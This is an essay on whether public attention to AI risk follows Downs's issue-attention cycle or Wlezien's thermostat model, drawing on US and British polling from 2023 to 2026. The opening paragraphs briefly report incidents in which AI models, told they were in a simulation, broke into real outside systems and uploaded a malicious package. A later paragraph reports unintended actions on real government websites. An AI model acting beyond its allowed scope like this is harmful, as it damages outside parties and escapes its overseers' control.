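The summer of 2026 brought the kind of dramatic events Downs had in mind. Between 30 July and 9 September, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

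CNN reported a similar problem at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and the Indian Express reported one at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

People in the AI industry were warning about AI risk at the same time. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The 2023 letter and statement had also come partly from insiders, but in 2026 insiders could cite things that models had already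 done.

It is too early to say whether coverage stayed higher afterwards, because the newspaper counts described above end in December 2025 or earlier. Gallup's technology category rose from below half a percent in May, June and July to 1% in August and September. The direction and timing fit an effect of these events, but the category had also reached 1% in December and April, before any of them, so the rise could easily be chance.

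New incidents also kept occurring. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Frequent incidents make lasting interest hard to distinguish from a series of short reactions. If each incident produced only two weeks of heavy coverage, but a new one occurred every two weeks, attention would look permanently high and then collapse as soon as companies fixed their testing procedures. A few months without a major incident would therefore be more useful for judging whether interest lasts than another burst of incidents.

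The StarLink case is a reason not to assume that the events will have a large effect on the public. It also had a frightening story and a company to blame, but attention hardly changed while a disputed election filled the news. In 2026 the incidents competed for attention with rising prices, the war with Iran and a midterm campaign, and had few identifiable victims. AI had an advantage that StarLink lacked, because many of the people calling for action ran the companies responsible.

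### AI risk in Downs's stages

AI risk fits the first stage well. For years before 2023, a small number of researchers were alarmed and almost nobody else paid attention, as the *Wall Street Journal* figure for 2016 suggests. The events of 2023 also resemble Downs's alarmed discovery, although they began with a popular product and a series of warnings, while his main example was a riot. Governments showed some of the confidence he described. According to Stanford HAI, Britain and the United States launched AI safety institutes in November 2023, and governments from Japan to Canada had pledged more by the following May.

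Public opinion fits the issue-attention cycle less well. Downs assumed that people who become alarmed about a problem also start to treat it as a priority. Most people came to say they were worried about AI, but hardly any called it their top priority. Because there is so little sign that AI had ever ranked highly, it is hard to say that the public lost interest in 2024 and 2025.

Downs's third stage, in which people learn what they would have to sacrifice to solve a problem, seems to have happened mainly among leaders. Slowing AI down could mean giving up investment, growth and perhaps a lead over China, and ministers and company chiefs often talked about these losses from 2024 onwards. Nobody had asked most voters to pay more or do without something they used every day, so they had not yet faced the sacrifices that Downs thought would weaken their concern.

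On this reading, government attention to catastrophic risk went through something like the full cycle, then returned in 2026, as Downs said it occasionally might. The new institutions helped bring it back, as his critics would have expected. In 2026, British government testers reported an incident separate from Anthropic's four, which was possible only because the government employed people to test models. News coverage of AI risk in general did not follow the cycle, since it was still growing when it should have been declining.

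### AI risk and Downs's three conditions

Downs's first condition is that only a minority suffers from the problem. Catastrophic AI risk is an unusual case because nobody has suffered the catastrophe yet, though everybody could. It still meets the condition by Downs's reasoning, since people have even fewer reminders in daily life of a disaster that has not happened than of a problem that affects a minority.

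AI's present harms come closer to meeting Downs's condition that a problem hurts a minority much more than most people. In Blue Rose Research's March 2026 polling, 79% of respondents were concerned that young people would find fewer jobs because of AI, compared with 56% who were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to it within a year. If AI began to put large numbers of people out of work, the harm would be widespread, more like inflation, and would no longer meet the condition.

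AI risk clearly meets the second condition, that the problem comes from arrangements that benefit the majority or a powerful minority. The same research produces the useful products and the dangerous abilities. Investors and some of the world's richest companies profit from it, and many people use the results. But the public can also blame a few wealthy villains, and Downs listed the presence of such villains among the reasons interest in pollution would last longer than usual.

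The third condition, that the problem is not exciting or no longer is, fits AI risk worst. Rogue machines were a popular subject for films long before chatbots existed, and an AI that breaks into a real company makes a better story than a slow rise in smog. But much of the technical work on AI safety is about test procedures and reporting rules, which are dull.

Together, the conditions suggest that attention to catastrophic risk should fade between incidents, but more slowly than attention to a duller problem. This judgement was made after the first surge, so what happens to the attention of 2026 will be a fairer test of it.

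### New models and daily use

Downs expected the media to drop a problem once its novelty wore off. AI companies release new models every few months or even weeks, so AI may never become old news the way urban poverty did. Each release gives journalists a reason to write about AI again and a chance to mention the risks.

Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, which found that reporting on AI had increased strongly but was largely positive and emphasized economics. Vicsek et al. found that articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools, as often happens in coverage of a product launch. New models therefore keep AI in the news more reliably than they keep AI risk there, and a spectacular launch could even displace a safety story.

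Daily use of AI could also either sustain concern about its risks or reduce it. Someone who uses a chatbot at work every day is regularly reminded that AI exists and is improving, whereas nobody had such a reminder of malnutrition in another part of the country. But familiarity can also calm people. Drivers see cars every day and rarely think about crashes, and someone whose chatbot has often been helpful may find it harder to imagine a similar system doing serious damage.

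The larger difference from Downs's example of pollution is that the problem itself is changing quickly. The chatbots the public discovered in 2023 could write an essay but could not have broken into a company's network on their own. If attention to AI risk keeps returning, one reason may be that people have something new to be alarmed about each time, which Downs's model does not take into account.

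## The thermostat model of public opinion

In Wlezien's model, public demand for more of a policy rises when there is less of it than people want and falls once there is enough, much as a thermostat turns the heating on and off. A new law can therefore reduce demand for regulation without convincing anyone that the problem has become smaller.

### A worked example

Suppose the typical resident of a city wants it to employ 60 food inspectors, and it employs 40. The preferred level, P*, is 60 and the policy, P, is 40, so the relative preference, R, is 20. If the city hires another 15 inspectors, R falls to 5, although residents still want 60. If the city then cuts the number to 45, R rises to 15, and a local newspaper might wrongly report that residents have become more worried about food safety.

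Now suppose the city hires the 15 inspectors but nobody notices. Residents still think there are 40, so R stays at 20. If the mayor instead announces 15 new inspectors and never hires them, R falls to 5, at least until someone finds out.

| Event | Preferred level | Actual policy | What people think policy is | Relative preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| City hires 15 inspectors | 60 | 55 | 55 | 5 |
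| New mayor cuts the number to 45 | 60 | 45 | 45 | 15 |
| City hires 15, but nobody notices | 60 | 55 | 40 | 20 |
| Mayor announces 15, but hires none | 60 | 40 | 55 | 5 |
| City hires 15 after a food poisoning outbreak | 75 | 55 | 55 | 20 |

In the last row, an outbreak has raised the preferred level to 75. R is the same as at the start, although residents now want more inspectors than they did then and the city employs more. Flat polls can therefore mean that nothing has happened, or that policy and the public's wishes have risen together.

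Wlezien didn't think people had such numbers in their heads, an idea he wrote "would border on the absurd". The model requires only that some people want more than others. These differences also let a poll detect a change in policy. If a city goes from 40 inspectors to 55, someone who wants 60 will still say there are too few, but someone who wants 50 will switch from "too few" to "too many".

### The equations

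Wlezien took his opinion data mainly from the General Social Survey, which began asking Americans in 1973 whether the country was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on various programmes. He measured R by subtracting the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little", and called the result net support. If 40% say "too little" and 15% say "too much", net support is 25.

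Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, a working paper, wrote the equation for public opinion as

Rₜ = a + β₁Pₜ + β₂Wₜ + eₜ

Here t is the year, P is spending, and W is the researcher's proxy for the preferred level, such as Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union in the case of defence. The constant is a, and e covers everything the model leaves out. Wlezien's 1995 version relates changes in net support to changes in the other quantities, but the reasoning is the same.

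The coefficient on policy, β₁, should be negative because policy is subtracted in R = P* − P. If every quantity were in the same units, β₁ would be −1, but net support is in percentage points and spending is in dollars, so the model predicts only the sign. If β₁ were zero, people would not be responding to policy. A positive β₁ could mean that the government persuades the public to want more of what the government is already doing.

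Leaving out W can hide the public's response to spending. When the Soviet Union looked more threatening, Americans wanted more defence and their government spent more on it. Net support might then barely change, and a researcher who ignored the threat could conclude that the public hadn't noticed the extra spending.

A second equation describes how governments respond to the public:

ΔPₜ = ρ + β₃Rₜ₋₁ + β₄Zₜ₋₁ + μₜ

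ΔP is the change in spending, Z is other influences (such as which party is in power), ρ is a constant and μ is the part left unexplained. β₃ should be positive, since a government that follows opinion spends more when people want more. The equation uses opinion from the year before because that is when governments make most of their decisions about a year's budget. Soroka and Wlezien warned that a positive β₃ doesn't prove that politicians follow the public, because both may be reacting to the same events.

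They also suggested multiplying R by the issue's salience, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the city is 20 inspectors short, β₃ is 0.5 and nothing else affects hiring. If salience is 1, the city hires ten inspectors in the first year and five in the second, and after five years it is less than one short. If salience is 0.1, it hires one inspector in the first year and is still more than 15 short after five. So if few people consider an issue important, most people could go on saying for years that government does too little about it. *Degrees of Democracy*, the 2010 book by Soroka and Wlezien that followed the working paper, concluded that governments are more likely to respond on salient issues.

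### American spending

Wlezien estimated the opinion equation for 1977 to 1991. When Congress raised defence appropriations by 1% after inflation, net support for more defence spending fell by 2.7 points. The standard error was 0.41, so the estimate is very unlikely to be due to chance. Fifteen years is a short series, and a single military build-up could have produced the whole result, but the estimate was still 2.5 points when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases.

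Demand for defence spending also tended to drift upward. If appropriations and dislike of the Soviet Union had stayed the same, net support would have risen by about 11.5 points a year. Congress had to increase appropriations by about 4.3% a year, after inflation, to stop demand from growing. A government that leaves a policy unchanged can therefore face rising demand for more of it.

Americans responded far less to social spending. Wlezien looked at spending on big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. Welfare was the only programme for which net support clearly fell when its own appropriations rose. But a 1% rise in total appropriations for the five programmes did reduce net support by about 0.18 points, one-fifteenth of the response for defence. Wlezien suggested that people had a general impression, such as that President Reagan had cut social programmes, without knowing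 which ones.

The model worked poorly for crime, foreign aid and space exploration. The estimate for crime had the right sign but was too imprecise to rely on. Wlezien thought the public took in little information about these areas because they mattered less to most people than defence and social programmes.

Demand for a policy can also fall because people need something else more. When a greater Soviet threat raised the preferred level of defence spending, net support for social programmes dropped slightly, even though social policy had not changed. Wlezien found no effect in the other direction.

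In these studies, people responded when Congress decided to spend money rather than when agencies later spent it, and most of the response to a defence budget was already visible in polls that December. Hartley and Russett had earlier found no response, which Wlezien attributed partly to their averaging all the polls from each year, since this mixes interviews from before and after a budget decision.

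### Britain, Canada and the United States

Soroka and Wlezien expected public opinion to respond less to policy changes in federal countries, where several governments make policy and it is harder to tell what "the government" is doing. They therefore predicted the strongest response in Britain, a weaker one in the United States and the weakest in Canada, where provinces run most of the large social programmes.

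The results fit this order. In American data from 1976 to 2002, net support fell as spending rose in all six areas studied. An extra $10 billion for defence, an increase of about 3.3%, reduced net support by 2.1 points. These estimates use money spent because Britain and Canada did not publish figures for appropriations. With American appropriations instead, the response was almost twice as large, as one would expect if people respond to spending decisions.

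In Britain, a £1 billion increase in defence spending, about 4%, reduced net support for more defence spending by 15 points. Britons also responded clearly to spending on health and education, and less reliably to spending on roads.

In Canada, public opinion responded clearly only on welfare and the environment. The defence estimate was positive until Soroka and Wlezien removed a time trend from the model, and even then the negative estimate was only marginally significant. Canadians seemed to notice the general direction of social spending but not changes to individual programmes, except welfare.

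Federalism is a sensible explanation, but three countries are too few to test it, since any other difference between them could produce the same order. Most of the Canadian estimates rest on only 14 years of data, so they could easily miss a real response. The researchers also filled gaps in the polling by drawing a straight line between the years on either side.

### How people learn about policy

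Most people know very little about the details of government, so it is surprising that the model works. Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien point out that the common explanation, that individual mistakes cancel out across a large population, cannot account for why opinion moves when policy does. If a thousand people guess at random whether defence spending has gone up, their average guess will be the same in a year of cuts as in a year of increases. For opinion to respond to policy, many people must be getting some accurate information.

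Soroka and Wlezien think the public learns about policy changes from the news. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), they found that television and newspaper coverage is a good indicator of where national policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds, not just the best informed. Wlezien's earlier results were more mixed, with people at all levels of education responding to defence appropriations but better-educated people responding more than others to social appropriations, which probably got less coverage.

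Studies of immigration in Europe show how much it matters how policy is measured. *Public opinion and immigration policy across Western Europe (1980–2017)* argues that opinion in 13 countries responds to immigration policy as a thermostat would. But studies that find this response often measure policy by the number of asylum seekers who arrive or by decisions on their applications. People can see new arrivals in their town or on television, but arrivals also depend on wars and on the policies of other countries. In 2020, for example, immigration to Germany fell by about 35%, while a new German law made it easier for some groups to enter and stay.

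In *Era of mass migration*, Hartzell (2025) tried to measure policy more directly. Hartzell and a team of coders read immigration bills from Belgium, Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands and classified each as supportive, restrictive or neutral. Public opinion hardly responded to the bills, which suggests that the public misses much of what happens in parliament. But this is weak evidence against the thermostat model, because the study counted proposed bills, few of which became law. The model does not predict that demand will fall when a bill fails and policy stays the same.

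### Party cues

Coggins and colleagues, in their 2021 book, doubt that people follow policy even as closely as Wlezien supposed. They think most Americans infer which way policy is moving from two facts: which party holds the presidency, and that Democrats generally want government to do more and Republicans less. These inferences are usually right, so opinion behaves much as it would if people had read the budget. Coggins and colleagues call this the implied thermostatic model.

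Coggins and colleagues include President Obama's health reform, the Affordable Care Act, among their examples. Its requirement that people buy insurance came from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the plan resembled one that Mitt Romney, a Republican, had introduced in Massachusetts. Americans still saw the law as decisively liberal. Coggins and colleagues argue that people inferred this from the Democrats who proposed and voted for it.

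Such inferences can move the polls even when nobody changes their mind about how much government they want. Suppose a third of voters want more government than Democrats provide, a third want less than Republicans provide, and the rest want something in between. Under a Democratic president, only the first third say government should do more. When a Republican takes over, the voters in between join them, and the share who want more rises from 33% to 67%.

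In *Beyond the Thermostat*, an earlier draft of the book, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on decades of American polls. They combined survey questions into a measure of how liberal opinion was on each issue, then calculated how far it moved each year away from the position of the president's party. A two-point liberal move under a Republican president counts the same as a two-point conservative move under a Democrat.

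On 20 of the 21 issues that regularly divide the parties, opinion moved away from the president's party on average, and about half of these shifts were statistically significant. Opinion usually moved by less than one point a year. On regulating business, the closest of these issues to AI regulation, it moved by an average of 0.4 points a year. The count of 20 out of 21 overstates the evidence because some of the measures overlap. For example, health includes healthcare reform, and privacy includes abortion.

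Public opinion did not move significantly against the president's party on any of the ten issues where the parties seldom or only occasionally disagree. These issues included crime, education, Social Security (the public pension system) and space exploration. On science and technology, opinion moved towards the president's party by about 1.5 points a year, though this estimate was very imprecise.

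Support for equal rights for black people, women and gay people followed a different pattern again. It rose over several decades whichever party was in power, partly because more liberal younger generations replaced older ones. In the model's terms, P* was rising, and there was no reason for it to fall when the presidency changed hands.

Coggins and colleagues sorted the issues into these groups by their own judgement, although they say the results did not influence them. For the published book, they used 27 series, each covering at least 40 years.

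Coggins and colleagues also disagree with Soroka and Wlezien about why the public doesn't respond on some issues. Soroka and Wlezien expect people to respond only on issues they care about, while Coggins and colleagues expect a response only where the parties regularly take opposite sides. Space exploration fits both explanations, since few people consider it important and the parties rarely fight over it. Social Security and crime matter to many people, so the lack of response on them seems to support the party explanation. But if Democratic and Republican presidents make much the same decisions about Social Security, the original thermostat model doesn't predict a response to a change of president either. A better test would be an important issue on which policy changed a lot while the parties agreed.

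### Policy or the president's party

A reaction against the president's party can look like a reaction to policy, because presidents usually move policy in the direction their party is known for. On immigration, the public may have been reacting to President Biden's party rather than to his policy. Good Authority's *Why Americans have reversed their thinking on immigration* describes how opinion turned against immigration after 2020. Many Americans thought Biden's administration was more pro-immigration, although it had taken both restrictive and liberal measures. Anyone who looked only at the polls and the president's name would probably have taken the shift for a response to more liberal policy.

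If people respond to policy, demand for regulation should fall after a president of either party signs a strict safety law. If they respond to which party holds the presidency, the law may make little difference, and demand should change mainly after the other party wins the presidency.

Some evidence suggests people respond to policy itself. Wlezien reported that the response to appropriations did not merely reflect the president's party, though he thought people were more likely to rely on such cues when information was scarce. Soroka and Wlezien also found that Americans' demand for spending on education and the environment fell as federal spending rose. In their 2018 draft, however, Coggins and colleagues found no significant movement against the president's party on either issue. The two studies used different years and questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

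American states offer a better comparison because they all share a president. If one state raises education spending and another cuts it, the president's party cannot explain why demand then falls in the first and rises in the second. Pacheco (2013), in *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States*, found that demand for more spending on education and welfare fell in states that spent more on them, even after accounting for federal spending. The response depended on how salient the issue was. State residents could still be taking cues from their governor's party, so a full test would also have to account for that party.

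Another method is to use surveys that were under way when a president announced a policy, comparing people interviewed before the announcement with those interviewed after it. The president is the same for both groups. *No Backlash to Value-Aligned Policies* did this for four immigration measures. Two were Obama's programmes to protect people from deportation, one for immigrants who had arrived as children and one for parents of citizens and permanent residents. The other two were Trump's ban on entry from several mainly Muslim countries and his suspension of many new green cards.

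Neither of Obama's programmes caused an immediate backlash against immigration. Trump's bans either had no effect or slightly increased support for immigration, and an increase would fit the thermostat model. These results count against a strong, rapid response to policy, at least on immigration. But they cover only a short period after each announcement, and people may need months of news coverage before they conclude that policy has really changed.

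Presidents who act against their party's reputation provide a particularly clear test of whether people respond to policy or only to the president's party. In 1996 Bill Clinton, a Democrat, signed a law that put time limits on cash welfare. Demand for welfare spending should have risen soon afterwards if people respond to policy, but stayed low until a Republican took office if they respond only to party. The first weeks after the presidency changes parties are also useful, because most policies have not yet changed.

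Pollsters who ask whether the government is doing enough could also ask what people think it is currently doing. The answers would distinguish someone who says "too little" because a new president seems hostile to regulation from someone who says it after hearing that a particular rule has been repealed. Without such questions, opinion is hardest to interpret when the party in power and the policy change together, as they did for AI when Trump took office and revoked Biden's order.

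## Support for AI regulation since 2023

If the thermostat model applies to AI, Americans' demand for regulation should have fallen after President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and risen after President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Many polls from these years covered AI, but most asked how people felt about the technology. Hardly any asked Americans the same question about regulation before and after the repeal.

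### AI policy from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Act | Effect on regulation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's order makes developers of the most powerful models report safety tests to the government | More |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act comes into force, with duties that start in stages | More |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Less |
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the House had passed | None |
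| Autumn 2025 | California passes laws on chatbots and on the most powerful models | More |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court | Less, if the challenges succeed |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the Act's duties for high-risk systems and bans AI "nudification" apps | Mixed |

Most Americans probably missed both Biden's executive order on AI and Trump's revocation of it. The order placed duties on a handful of companies and on federal agencies, so chatbot users would not have seen a difference. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in a list of more than 70 of Biden's orders and memoranda. People were more likely to form an impression that the new president wanted less regulation than to learn that he had revoked this particular order.

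The fight over state laws was easier to follow, but its outcome was confusing. Congress rejected a freeze on those laws, Trump then sought a similar result through the courts, and states kept passing laws. Soroka and Wlezien expected the public to respond less when several governments make policy at once. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's report on two surveys from that year, found that 33% of Americans were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI.

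Companies know the EU's AI Act well, but by 2026 most Europeans had had little chance to notice it, because its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, had not started. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the July amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so it removed no protections that people already had. The amendment also banned apps that produce fake nude pictures. The ban is much easier to understand than the delay, so a European who heard about the amendment could easily have concluded that regulation was getting stricter.

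In September 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). This news probably had a far larger audience than any of the acts in the table, but it concerned companies' requests rather than policy. No pollster seems to have asked Americans whether they had heard of Biden's order or its repeal, so these judgements about visibility are educated guesses.

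### Three measures of concern

The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. It measures the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks the share who think AI does more harm than good. In Britain, the official statistics agency asks whether AI has more risks than benefits (ONS, 2026).

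| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, US | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More harm than good, US | | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
| More risks than benefits, Britain | | | 26% | 25% | | 38% |

The only large change in the first row came too early for Biden's order to have caused it. Concern rose from 38% in mid-December 2022 to 52% at the start of August 2023, almost three months before Biden signed the order (Pew Research Center, 2026). Concern has hardly changed since, through both the order and its repeal.

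Gallup's figures look more thermostatic, with less worry while the order was in force and more after Trump revoked it. The low 2025 reading complicates this pattern. Gallup asked the question in May 2026, and if it also asked around May in 2025, worry was still nine points below its 2023 level months after the repeal. Gallup's data alone could be read as a delayed response to policy, but Pew's show no response. The questions differ enough to explain some of this discrepancy, since Pew asks how people feel about AI's growing use and Gallup asks them to judge its effects.

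The repeal of the American order could explain Britain's 13-point rise only if Britons were following American policy closely, because the order never applied in Britain. Changes to the survey might account for some of the rise. ONS shows respondents a definition of AI first, and between 2024 and 2026 it replaced "computer programs or machines" with "a technology" and added self-driving vehicles to the examples. The share answering "don't know" also fell from 10% to 5%, but that would explain only five of the 13 points even if everyone who made up their mind had decided that the risks were greater.

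Pew also changed its survey. The 2021 question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". The wording changed in 2022, but concern stayed almost the same. Everyone on Pew's panel answered online until June 2024, and since then a few have answered by telephone. Neither change coincides with the jump in concern in 2023.

All three questions measure concern, and none mentions the government. Even people who are enthusiastic about AI often want more regulation of it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reported that 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative impact. Concern and demand for regulation are correlated, but a change in one is weak evidence of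 a change in the other.

### Questions about regulation

Annenberg's question is much closer to relative preference. It asks whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, the same form as the spending questions Wlezien used. In February and March 2026, 65% said "too little" and 8% "too much". In June and July the figures were 68% and 8%. Net support ("too little" minus "too much") rose from 57 to 60.

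The rise could easily be due to chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center estimated that the share answering "too little" rose by 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 12 points over the same four months, so the survey could detect a large shift. Both rounds came more than a year after Trump revoked Biden's order, so comparing them can't establish whether demand for regulation was lower while the order was in force.

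The same problem affects an older question about whether the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI. In trend figures from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share saying it was not doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. This rise is consistent with a slow thermostatic response to the repeal, but because the series starts after the repeal, it is equally consistent with any other cause of rising worry.

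In a 2024 Pew survey, taken before the repeal, 58% of people were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, presents these figures as verdicts on what the government had already done ("not gone far enough" and "gone too far"). Net support was 37 on Pew's question and 57 on Annenberg's, but this difference does not show that the repeal raised demand by 20 points.

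A June 2026 poll for The Center Square, an American news service, found that 45% of registered voters thought there was too little regulation of AI, 23% about the right amount and 13% too much. That is net support of 32 points, which would mean that demand had fallen slightly since 2024. Annenberg's second survey, which began less than two weeks later, found net support of 60 points. One reason for the gap may be that almost a fifth of The Center Square's voters gave none of the three answers, compared with 1% of Annenberg's respondents. Whatever the cause, the choice of pollster makes more difference here than the repeal plausibly could.

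Some polls from the autumn of 2026 came closer to measuring P*, the preferred level of policy. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. A strict law would not give these people a reason to stop favouring a slower pace. If pollsters asked both this question and Annenberg's every year, the answers could show whether the public had got the policy it wanted or no longer wanted it.

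Other pollsters also found majorities for slowing AI development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slower development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to keep a lead over other countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The 73% is striking because leaders had spent two years talking mostly about the race with China. But the question asked people to choose between two aims without mentioning the drawbacks of either, and respondents may have assumed that the United States could be careful and still stay ahead.

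### Advancing capability

AI improved in every year these polls cover. If people reacted only to what it could do, concern should have risen throughout, whatever governments did.

This explanation fits 2023 best. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks before Pew's December survey, and by August 2023 concern had risen by 14 points. It fits the next three years poorly, because AI advanced quickly while Pew's measure of concern stayed between 50% and 52%.

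People may respond only to the abilities they notice. Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and 2026 whether AI was better or worse than people at various tasks. The share who thought it was worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. These are small changes for three years of rapid progress, and Americans still rated AI below people at every task included in both surveys. If the public's idea of what AI can do changes this slowly, concern could lag years behind the technology.

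On the other hand, a slight majority said in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected. More people also had first-hand experience of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed the question.

Using AI does not seem to make people more worried about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Heavy users were also less likely to say the government had done too little (63% versus 71%). Some of this difference must be because people who dislike AI avoid it. Young adults are an exception, since they use chatbots more than older people and have become more worried each year since 2024.

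The security incidents of summer 2026 showed a dangerous ability in a form that anyone could understand, which made them an unusually good test of whether events raise public concern. General concern barely changed. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. Gottfried and colleagues found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported 64% from an AP-NORC poll.

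Reuters reported a record in September, when 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. But Reuters and Ipsos had been asking the question only since March, and the rise was no larger than the poll's margin of error. Fear of extinction may have grown more than the general concern these questions measure, but Quinnipiac's finding that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival has no earlier reading to compare it with.

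### The party out of power

Overall concern about AI in Pew's surveys has been flat since 2023, but it has fallen among Republicans and risen among Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found that concern among Republicans fell by nine points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50%, while concern among Democrats rose from 46% to 51%. A year later it was 49% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats, according to Roser. Under both Biden and Trump, the party that did not hold the presidency was the more concerned one.

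YouGov's polls show a similar divide on extinction. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals, while it was 45% and 44% among conservatives. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

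YouGov, which CBS News also usually uses for its polls, recruits respondents from an online panel that anyone can join. Roser excluded such polls from his comparison because they can be very inaccurate. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. A trend within one pollster's panel is more reliable than a single figure because the same kinds of people tend to be missing each time, and a 19-point rise among liberals is hard to dismiss. Pew, Gallup, Annenberg, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac all start from random samples. Ipsos runs both kinds of panel, and Reuters described its September poll only as an online survey.

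The clearest sign of a partisan reaction is the change in who trusts the government to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Republicans went from being 16 points more sceptical than Democrats to 13 points less sceptical.

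Some of that swing has nothing to do with AI, because people generally trust the government more when their own party runs it. Pew also asked about confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, which is a useful comparison because the companies, unlike the government, did not change hands in January 2025. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in the companies. By 2026 the figures were 53% and 65%, a swing of 13 points. The Washington Times (2026) described the same partisan split in the Axios Harris ranking of company reputations, and linked it to an administration that favours AI and has reversed earlier federal oversight. Partisanship therefore appears to have changed how Americans see the AI industry as well as how they see the government.

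Party alone cannot explain concern about AI or support for regulating it. Concern among Democrats rose from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president. Most Republicans also want more regulation from a Republican government, which would be unlikely if partisans were only criticizing the other side. In Annenberg's surveys, 53% of Republicans said there was "too little" regulation in early 2026 and 58% said so in the summer, compared with 77% and 80% of Democrats.

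Voters had not turned to the Democrats on AI either. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues, and AI regulation divided the parties least. They were still far apart on it, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying Harris would have done better.

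A change of president therefore explains quite well who is worried about AI, but it explains much less well why overall national concern was so high in 2023 or why it stayed high.

The party figures also fit the thermostat model poorly, though they don't refute it. Under the model, everyone who noticed that the repeal had reduced regulation, including Republicans, should have wanted more of it than before. Instead, concern among Republicans fell. But concern is different from relative preference, and nobody asked Republicans Annenberg's question while Biden was president.

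### Worry about jobs

Fear of job losses matches the recent rise in negative views of AI better than the other explanations do. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% in the Quinnipiac University Poll, and the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. In Gallup's surveys, the same two views rose by six and eight points respectively between 2025 and 2026. The share of employed Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned AI might make their own job obsolete fell from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in April 2025, then rose to 30% in March 2026, a trend similar to that of Gallup's "more harm than good" responses.

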